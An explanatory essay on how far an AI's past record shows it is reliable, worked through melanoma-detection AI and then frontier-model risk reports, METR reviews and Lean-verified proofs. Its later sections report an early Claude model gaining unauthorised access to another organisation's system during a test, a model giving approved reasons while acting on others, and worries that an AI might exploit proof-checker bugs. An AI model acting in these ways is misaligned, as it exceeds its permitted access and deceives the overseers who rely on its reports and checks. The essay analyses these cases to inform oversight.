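Clinics seldom biopsy moles that an AI has cleared, so its misses can go uncounted. Studies of doctors have the same gap. In their review of naked-eye diagnosis, Dinnes and colleagues found eight studies of referred patients that included only lesions chosen for removal. Applied to 1,000 lesions with 90 melanomas, the average result implies 21 misses. These were lesions that the doctor thought were probably not melanoma but removed anyway. The studies could not count melanomas that doctors did not remove. Three studies of a first inspection implied only 7 misses, but the confidence interval for their sensitivity ran from 26% to almost 100%.

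Checking only the cases an AI flags can make its record look much better than it is. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 moles, flags 230 and clears 770. The flagged moles include 40 melanomas and the cleared moles include 10. If the clinic biopsies only the flagged moles, the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it is actually 80% because the AI caught 40 of the 50 melanomas.

The clinic could correct this by also biopsying a random tenth of the cleared moles. On average, those 77 biopsies would find one of the 10 missed melanomas. Since each sampled mole stands for ten,

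estimated sensitivity = melanomas caught / (melanomas caught + misses found / share sampled)

= 40 / (40 + 1/0.1) = 80%

The sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the missed melanomas, in which case the estimate is still 100%. A larger sample would be more reliable, but it means removing more harmless moles. Repeat photographs or a later search of a cancer register spare patients the surgery but take longer.

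The ABCDE criteria or another rule can help by picking out which of the moles the AI cleared are most worth a biopsy. But if the clinic checks only those moles, its record will leave out melanomas that lack the rule's signs. At the specialist clinic with 100 melanomas, the AI missed 8, and the rule, at the correlation seen in the German hospitals, flagged 4.8 of those. The AI's sensitivity would appear to be 92 out of 96.8, or 95%, when it is really 92%. The 3.2 uncounted melanomas would tend to be small and symmetrical. The clinic therefore also needs to check a random sample of the moles that both the AI and the rule cleared.

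### When the pathologist may be wrong

A biopsy doesn't always settle whether a patient has melanoma. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore and colleagues asked 187 American pathologists to diagnose slides from a set of 240 biopsies, then compared their answers with the consensus of three experts.

| Experts' consensus | Pathologists who agreed |
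|---|---|
| Harmless or only slightly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | 40% |
| Early invasive melanoma | 43% |
| More advanced invasive melanoma | 72% |

Agreement was worst in the middle of the range, where a small, early melanoma is likely to fall. The experts could be wrong too, since they looked at the same slides.

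The difficulty remains with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a review, describes a system that disagreed with a pathologist on 18% of melanomas and 20% of moles. Those figures can't show whether the system or the pathologist was right. The system could answer only "mole" or "melanoma", although many lesions fall in between.

If an AI and the reference diagnosis make their mistakes independently, it is easy to work out how the AI will appear to perform on a yes-or-no question. Let a be the AI's true accuracy and r the accuracy of the reference:

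measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The second term counts the cases where the AI and the reference are both wrong, because the AI gets credit for those too. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, a perfect AI scores 90%, an AI that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The better of the last two still scores higher, but by 8 points instead of 10. But if an AI has learned from the same pathologists who mark its answers, it may have learned their mistakes. If it learned all of them, it would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time.

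Having several pathologists read each slide reduces this problem, but going back to the ABCDE criteria doesn't, because the look of a mole's border is weaker evidence than the cells under the microscope.

Even a correct melanoma diagnosis may not help the patient, because some melanomas would never have caused harm. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. In *The Rapid Rise in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnoses* (2021), Welch, Mazer and Adamson pointed out that Americans were receiving the diagnosis about six times as often as 40 years earlier, while the death rate had changed little. They attributed much of the rise to more skin checks and biopsies. An AI that finds even more of these harmless cancers would improve its measured sensitivity while causing needless surgery and worry.

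No pathologist can reliably tell which early melanomas are harmless. To find out whether an AI's extra detections help, researchers would have to assign some patients to be examined with the AI and others without it, then count advanced cancers and deaths in both groups for years.

The ABCDE criteria might accidentally reduce overdiagnosis, because they exclude many small lesions. But there is no good evidence that the melanomas they miss are the harmless ones, and these include nodular melanomas, which are among the deadliest.

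### Records that go out of date

An accurate record of past performance can stop being a good guide if the patients or the equipment change. Many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tracked these warnings in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Soon after the first COVID-19 cases arrived, daily alerts had risen by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so the increase doesn't prove that the software had become less accurate. But doctors could no longer use its 2019 results to judge how far to trust an alert.

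If a new camera makes every photograph redder, a melanoma clinic could notice the effect on its AI by tracking what share of moles the AI flags. The clinic wouldn't need a human rule for this, and a rule might not help, because the redder photographs could also mislead a person judging colour from them. A gradual loss of sensitivity may not change that share much, so the clinic would also need to test the AI on a fresh set of biopsied cases whenever it changed its camera or its AI.

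### Harm that must not happen even once

Counting failures works only if people can tolerate some. Suppose an AI handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 cases without a failure are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million cases.

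Clinics can build a record on melanoma because doctors miss some melanomas too, so an AI that misses a similar number during a trial does no extra harm. Developers of the most powerful AI systems can't build a record this way for the worst harms. They worry that a model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims they didn't intend, and that it might cause a catastrophe.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore relies on indirect evidence. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Other claims draw on experiments with deliberately flawed training, on tests of the models and on safeguards. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

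METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's argument about misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing.

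If a system is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, its good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Such a successor can also arrive quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

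The record of failures may be incomplete. In an earlier review, from March, METR (2026) based some of its confidence in the model Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without major incidents. But in January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three such incidents but had not covered the transcripts containing this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

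Checking whether a model reasons in approved ways wouldn't reliably fill this gap, because a misaligned model could give approved reasons and act on others, as the model in the loan experiment did. Limits on what an AI can do are more useful because they don't depend on its reasons. These limits can also fail. In all four incidents, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. But engineers can safely test a limit like that by trying to connect to the internet before the AI starts work. They can repeat the test as often as they like to build a record of how reliable the limit is, which nobody can safely do for the AI.

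### A result that a program can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept an AI's result without a track record and without following its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and then the most famous open problem in the subject. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report, noted that nobody had yet understood the proof.

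The community's statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains why that was enough. Experts had already agreed on how to write the hypothesis in Lean, so Alpöge couldn't choose a version that was easier to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the agreed one. Several checking programs, written independently in different languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules that passed, and one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes.

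Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the number of bugs people found in Lean's checkers with the help of AI spiked earlier in the year. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

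Lean checks every step of a proof, so this was more than a check of the final answer. It requires only that each step follow logically, so it accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks to a mathematician. A sound checker also rejects any proof of a false theorem. The ABCDE criteria offer neither guarantee, because a melanoma can look harmless when judged by them, and an AI can have a good reason for its verdict that they don't mention.

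A clinic can learn enough from results to do without a rule audit, even though diagnosis will never be as certain as a checked proof. It needs reliable diagnoses for the moles that the AI flagged and for a random sample of those it cleared. The patients have to include enough people of every kind that the clinic treats, and the results have to come from the AI and camera it uses now. The clinic also has to be able to tolerate the AI's mistakes while it collects these results. A large hospital could meet these conditions for the question of whether a mole is melanoma, but would struggle to meet them for whether removing the mole will help the patient live longer.

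When the results are inadequate, an auditor can use a rule to decide which moles to examine next. The rule can't replace the missing results, because it is itself based on older ones. The 6-millimetre criterion, for example, is based on hospital records that also lack results for small moles.
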